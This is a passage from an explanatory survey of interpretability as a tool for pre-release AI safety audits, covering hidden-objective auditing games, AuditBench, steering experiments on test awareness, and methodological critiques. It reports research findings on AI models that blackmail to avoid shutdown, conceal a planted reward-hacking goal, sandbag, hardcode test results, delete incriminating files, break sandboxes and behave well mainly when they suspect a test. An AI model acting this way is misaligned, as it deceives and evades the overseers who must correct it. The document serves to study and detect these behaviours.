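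Interventions don't always settle what a word means, either. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that awareness of the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and that a model which never writes "this is a test" will reason differently from then on.

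He would use the J-lens mainly to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers would then check with other methods. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for monitoring either. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, without using the J-space, as Sonnet did when it continued the Spanish passage.

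## Interpretability in audits before release, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have started using some of these tools before they release a model, to look for problems that ordinary testing might miss. If auditors find nothing in a new model, they can't tell whether the model is fine or their tools are too weak. Researchers at Anthropic therefore planted a problem in a model and checked who could find it.

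### A planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) builds on a known weakness of AI training. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores an assistant's replies, and the assistant can exploit errors in the scores. The reward model might, for example, overrate recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it to conceal that aim.

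Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the aim.

This doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. The winning teams could examine activations with sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, and no team had just one of the two. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims only that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. A single losing team is also weak evidence about what people can find through prompts alone.

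### Fifty-six models with secrets

People who have played such a game know the answer, so they can't play it again with a different tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation as often as needed. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

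The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess to be right. The agent could always chat with the model in the ordinary way, and it usually had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
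| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the agent often used the tools badly or not at all. For example, the agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

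Sheshadri and colleagues tested five interpretability tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The tools helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, the auditing agent did nearly 4 points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

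The tools could make a large difference in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It noticed in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the helper-assisted black-box tools. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder's features were relevant to this behaviour too, but the agent saw them and still asked generic questions about coding.

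So some of the failures are due to the agent, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. But the planted behaviours come from narrow extra training, which tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so real problems could be harder to find by looking inside the model. Allowing ten guesses also makes every tool look better than it would in an audit that had to reach one conclusion.

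Two other results are more favourable to internal access. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), though that doesn't mean interpretability would have been enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. This method needs an earlier version of the model, which a developer auditing its own model always has.

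### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first such audit of a leading language model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early stage of post-training with the finished model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those whose activity had increased most.

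This cast doubt on Anthropic's other safety tests. Claude rarely misbehaves when it writes that a scenario looks like a test, so its good results might not carry over to real use. Discarding the transcripts in which it writes this would solve the problem only if Claude always says so when it recognises a test.

To test how much the recognition mattered, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each one in turn.

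| Scenarios | Model said it was in a test | Misconduct, normal model | Misconduct, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength caused no misconduct on the invented temptations, so the effect isn't just damage from steering. The effect is also fairly small. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second without steering. Anthropic concludes that the newer model improved partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests.

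Steering may change more than the model's recognition of tests. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" also promotes the word "fraud", and a model that is less sensitive to fraud might go along with misconduct whether or not it treats the situation as real. Anthropic can't rule out that its vectors mix recognition of tests with something about ethics, although it considers this unlikely. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning about whether to do so, which could mean steering had impaired its judgement.

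The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. In 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model, the features' strength predicted misconduct slightly better than chance when the model hadn't mentioned a test. So the features probably play a small part in normal behaviour.

Anthropic used these findings mainly as reassurance, since even when steered, the model behaved at least as well as its predecessors. The findings were one part of a much larger assessment that relied mostly on the model's behaviour. The audit found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warned that the search was far from conclusive.

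Outsiders checked the model's behaviour more than its internals. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5, when asked, was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that the ability was already there and training made the model use it more. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives an independent account of the steering results, but readers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights aren't public.

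### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, adding a biology test and tests for deception and sycophancy. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. thezvi also reports that steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but may have done little to reduce its unspoken recognition of them. If so, the experiment doesn't show how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

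For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at what was active inside the model during misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, lists autoencoder features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that it internally represents those actions as transgressions while taking them. It is hard to tell a mistake from a knowing violation from behaviour alone, so this evidence is useful, but it depends on the researchers having labelled the internal signals correctly.

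Interpretability has a limited role in the release documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports its view of misalignment with eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work, is one of four arguments for that claim. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it had found inside a model.

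Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. It suspected that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). Anthropic again rated the risk as low and named interpretability as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release.

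thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such judgements rest on impressions, because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that the models Anthropic uses as evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

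Google uses probes in Gemini to screen users' requests after release. OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and other outside assessors could eventually provide the independent check that Anthropic's interpretability results mostly lack.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the long-term aim to a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with its other strengths and weaknesses. He thought such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

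The goal was more ambitious than his own forecast. In the same essay, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

He gave no number for "most", so the goal can't be tested precisely, but the published evidence is well short of any natural reading of it. In the AuditBench experiments, the agent's average success rate with interpretability tools was below 50%, even on the easiest models and with ten guesses per run. A stronger agent might do better, and Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published. But in its Mythos 5.2 release, Anthropic still presents interpretability as one source of evidence among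 several, not as a scan that catches most problems.

### Nanda's case for several layers

Neel Nanda replied to Amodei's essay within weeks, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He answers an argument he used to accept, that a sufficiently capable deceptive AI could behave well whenever it is observed but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda still accepts that such an AI could behave well under observation. He objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

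One reason Nanda gives is that the tools make errors, and researchers have no list of a model's true features or thoughts to check them against. Proving that something is absent is harder still. An auditor who finds no sign of deception has to ask whether the search missed it, and how much of the model they would need to understand to be sure.

One commenter answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the small parts of models they describe. The idea is sound in principle, but nobody is close to being able to use it.

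A stronger reply is that researchers have shown black-box methods to work well mostly on experimental models, whereas companies work hard to make a commercial model's replies sound friendly and safe. A commercial model's internals might therefore be more reliable evidence than its replies. Later results from Sheshadri and colleagues are some evidence against this, because stronger training against confession made the interpretability tools less useful too.

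Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and he suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". Amodei's claim is about detecting most problems in the models of 2027, which is a much lower bar. Nanda revised his post after noticing that this claim was weaker than the one he had set out to refute.

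He recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods. Suppose behavioural tests catch 70 of 100 dangerous models and interpretability catches 40. If the two fail independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 of the 100. If interpretability catches only models that the behavioural tests have already caught, together they still miss 30. A second method is therefore most valuable when it fails on different models from the first, even if it is weaker. Nobody has measured how much the two methods' failures overlap in real audits.

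In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explains that his team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its methods by how well they do on concrete safety tasks. One of his examples is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple steering was more useful than more complicated methods. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

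Barez and colleagues also treat interpretability as one method among many, and find it unclear whether current techniques can deal with the dangers that behavioural tests miss. Adding a tool can make an audit worse. In the AuditBench experiments, steering models towards honesty often produced admissions of faults the models didn't have. The auditing agent followed these false leads and found the real behaviour less often than with no extra tool.

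## How results are checked, and what a short record leaves open

Developers now use interpretability in decisions about releasing models, although most of the tools are only a few years old. Their age is a reason for caution only because young fields tend to share certain problems. In such fields, few outsiders have repeated the results, most tests use small models, and authors choose their own examples. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure success, and many results share assumptions that a later finding may overturn. These problems affect transformer interpretability to different degrees.

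### Repeating a result

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability results outsiders have repeated. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and that developers of medical AI or autonomous systems make little use of its findings because they can't certify them. Nanda's team repeated part of Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, and the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the 2025 deception probe, but both replications agreed only partly with the originals.

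*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability research by running it as well as reading the write-up. Its replication tasks include the Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for comparing years. Both are among the best-known results in the field, so replicating them would be weak evidence about the hundreds of papers that nobody has tried to repeat.

Rerunning the same code with the same settings is an easy test. A harder one is to vary the choices that another competent researcher might have made differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) did this for circuits, and published its analysis plan before starting the main experiment. It reports a "flip rate" of 0.73, its measure of how unstable the evidence was when those choices changed. The choice of metric mattered most, but holding it constant removed only 0.14 of the 0.73, so agreeing on one metric would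 leave most of the instability in place.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to also check findings across training runs. They cite a study in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers depending on the random seed. In another study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and found that certain attention patterns correlated with certain behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A correlation that holds across so many models is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. This check is usually too expensive for a large commercial model.

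### Small models and chosen examples

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that papers on circuit methods tend to use one or two tasks and one or two models. Researchers no longer test their methods only on small models, however. Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens on versions of Claude, and Google uses probes in Gemini. But outsiders can't repeat these experiments without access to the weights. Independent tests mostly use models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and most evidence about the largest models comes from the companies that make them.

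The complaint that papers choose their examples selectively is well supported. Barez and colleagues report that papers often present selected cases and leave out failures and the share of inputs a method covers. Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. That estimate is useful partly because such figures are rare.

Chosen examples can mislead even when they are all accurate. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the researchers' examples is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. More examples of the same kind can't settle which it is, but sentences about female doctors and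 male nurses could.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a real model. Researchers had identified, in text formatted as a chat, a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

### A shared benchmark

Shared tasks and hidden test data would solve several of these problems. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, is the broadest attempt so far. Mueller and colleagues selected four tasks. Two of them, the Mary-and-John sentences and two-digit arithmetic, were already popular in the field. They chose the other two, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, because researchers had hardly studied them. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

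One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Earlier papers used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs a task and for how closely it matches the full model, so MIB scores the two separately. A circuit that recovers 110% of the model's preference for the right answer performs well but doesn't match the model. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The table gives the average distance from a perfect match, so 0 is best.

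| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The multi-step version of edge attribution patching did best overall. It only estimates the effect of each patch, yet on Qwen it beat the exact calculation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the exact method too few examples because it is slow. Both methods also score connections one at a time, so they can miss what happens when several change together.

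The scores are less impressive than they look because the average gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with more than half of the model's connections determine half of the score, and those with less than 1% determine about 1% of it. A method could therefore score 0.01 even if all its circuits with less than 1% of the connections failed completely, and most circuits that people can hope to understand are that small.

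Researchers on the other track look for where a model stores an intermediate step. For example, a model that adds the way children do at school would carry a 1 in 17 + 25 and nothing in 30 + 47. If researchers have found the activation that holds the carried digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for a variable from examples of it, was the best method overall. On the multiple-choice questions, it located the position of the right answer in Gemma 2 2B with an average accuracy of 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selecting individual entries of the activation, 51% for selecting SAE features, and 44% for copying the whole activation. SAE features were generally no better than the plain entries, which agrees with the other negative results on using SAEs for known concepts.

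No method found good evidence of a carried digit. Gemma's results were no better than chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. The models may add without carrying, as Anthropic's graph of 36 + 59 suggests for Claude 3.5 Haiku, or they may represent the digit in a form these methods can't detect.

Other teams have since improved on the original results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), successful approaches to finding circuits included combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable. Nonlinear methods did much better at locating variables, but their results need some care, because a flexible enough method can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, including one with random weights.

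### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods that align a network with an algorithm have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

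The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and count how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

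*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but did not reliably beat the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the copies only in the middle layers. In the probes for the location of places, the word vectors of a small Pythia model alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

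These results don't mean that BERT has no information about sentiment, because a probe, like an SAE, can learn from the word vectors of a random network. But comparing a probe with guessing can't show whether it uses something the model computed or something already in the words.

Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and repeating the analysis on a half-trained version of the model tests whether the finding depends on later training. Most of these controls take little compute because they don't require training a new model.

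A result that beats every control can still be one of several that fit equally well, as with the 45,000 explanations of one small XOR network. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. A circuit with only the first head passes the usual test, and so does a circuit with only the second. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right. Ablating one head at a time in the full model shows that neither circuit can be the whole explanation, because the model still produces the answer after each ablation.

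More varied interventions can rule out some explanations. Where several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report all of them, or at least to say that they exist. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. That exemption seems right, though readers can't always tell from a paper whether the work is exploratory.

### Five questions about three heads

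Barez and colleagues propose judging all mechanistic claims on five dimensions. One such claim is that GPT-2 small answers "Mary" because three name mover heads copy her name.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence for the three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the heads matter as much as the method suggests? | They had large direct effects on the answer, but removing all three reduced the preference for "Mary" by only 5% |
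| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do they account for? | They belong to a 26-head circuit that keeps 87% of the preference, with every MLP left in place |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | The circuit's score depends on the order of the names and on how one averages |
| Causal validity | Are the heads necessary, sufficient and specific to this task? | Other heads can replace them, and they depend on signals from earlier heads |
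| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict what the model will do? | It correctly predicted more errors when both names were repeated, but nobody compared people with and without the explanation |

The original claim looks weaker in this table than it did alone, but not false. It would be more accurate to say that the three heads normally do much of the copying, but other heads can take over, and the three depend on the rest of the model to determine which name to copy.

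The formulas need similar care. Barez and colleagues define necessity as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the heads / normal performance)

For the name movers this gives 0.05, which makes them look unimportant because the backup heads compensate for their removal. Specificity is the effect on the chosen task divided by the sum of the effects on that task and on a set of control tasks. If removing the heads lowers performance by 3 points on names and by 1 point on each of two control tasks, specificity is 3/5, or 60%. With seven such control tasks, the same heads would score 30%. The framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a scoring system, and Barez and colleagues intend the formulas as examples.

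### Reasons for more confidence

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, who can't rerun a brain with one cell changed. Anyone with a model's weights can repeat a run exactly, change a single number, and see what follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, though critical, makes the same point. Researchers can usually settle disputes about what happens after a particular intervention within days, but disputes about what the intervention means take longer.

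Independent methods also sometimes agree. ACDC automatically recovered the circuit for comparing years that researchers had found by hand. Arora and colleagues found a step from Dallas to Texas in neurons, after Anthropic had used transcoders to find one in a different model. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiments on the S-inhibition heads with new data and again found that the name and its position were partly separate signals. Such agreement is good evidence that a result isn't a quirk of one tool, but weaker evidence against a mistake that the tools share, and most of them rely on some form of patching or ablation.

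Critics have been fairly quick too. The main challenge to causal tracing came a year after the original paper. Doubts about measuring the Mary-and-John circuit emerged after two years, as did the main tests of SAEs against simpler methods. Researchers revised the account of what induction heads do for few-shot learning after three years. These are well-known cases, and critics may never examine less prominent results.

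If serious objections typically take one to three years to appear, a result from 2022 that has survived repeated testing deserves more confidence than a similar one from 2026. Most of the work on attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens is still within that period. But a result's age adds very little confidence if nobody has tried to repeat it.

### A paradigm, or a good one

Researchers often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks a paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the assumptions, methods and exemplary results that scientists in a mature field share. Lee Sharkey, who helped to develop parameter decomposition, rejected this description in 2025. He thinks the field does have a paradigm, but that the version built on superposition and sparse dictionaries is in crisis. Parameter decomposition is a possible successor, so he has some stake in this diagnosis.

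Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers must agree on before they have a paradigm. Most accept that networks represent features, that circuits combine these features, and that interventions are the way to test a claim. But they disagree about the basic unit, a question Mueller and colleagues call "hotly debated". MIB accepts neurons, directions, SAE features and nonlinear features so that researchers can compare them. So Sharkey is probably right that a paradigm exists, but his critics can reasonably reply that it isn't a good one yet.

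A shared paradigm also means that one mistaken assumption can undermine many papers at once. Biderman and colleagues give the older example of neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons once seemed a promising route to interpretability, but their selectivity turned out to be a side effect of training and not a useful way to explain capable models. Lan and colleagues propose a system that records which arguments each claim depends on. If a later result overturned the idea that features are directions, for instance, readers could look up which findings relied on it.

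### Useful tools or complete understanding

Researchers also disagree about the goal. In the pragmatic programme that Nanda set out in December 2025, researchers start from a safety problem and choose a measurable proxy task, such as getting a model to reveal a secret planted in it. A method succeeds if it does better on that task than simpler alternatives, whether or not anyone can explain how the whole model works. The ambitious programme aims at complete understanding. Cammarata hopes to reach it by studying neurons, Sharkey by studying weights, and OpenAI researchers by training sparse models that are easier to interpret. The programme would succeed if it produced a description good enough to predict what a model does on untested inputs.

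The same evidence can therefore count heavily against one programme and barely against the other. When linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, a pragmatist has a good reason to switch to probes. Someone who wants to understand the whole model may not care, since a probe explains very little. If two incompatible circuits fit a network equally well, the ambitious researcher has a serious problem, because at most one of them can be the algorithm the network runs. This is much less of a problem for the pragmatist.

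Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are closer to the pragmatic side. They think the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. They propose to judge a finding by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research and whether anyone has validated it, but they want exploratory work to continue. Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, standards that either programme could adopt.

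The pragmatic programme can build a track record faster, because a proxy task gives an answer within weeks. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that even a practical benchmark can reward a method that has found nothing if the benchmark lacks a control or an error estimate. A proxy can also differ from the real problem, so a tool that finds a planted secret may still miss a motive that a model acquired gradually.

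Researchers in the ambitious programme have a harder time showing progress, because there is no accepted measure of how much of a model they understand. The programme's supporters can reply that complete understanding would help with dangers for which nobody has thought of a proxy task. That is a good reason to continue the work, but it is of very little help to a developer who must decide this year whether to release a model.
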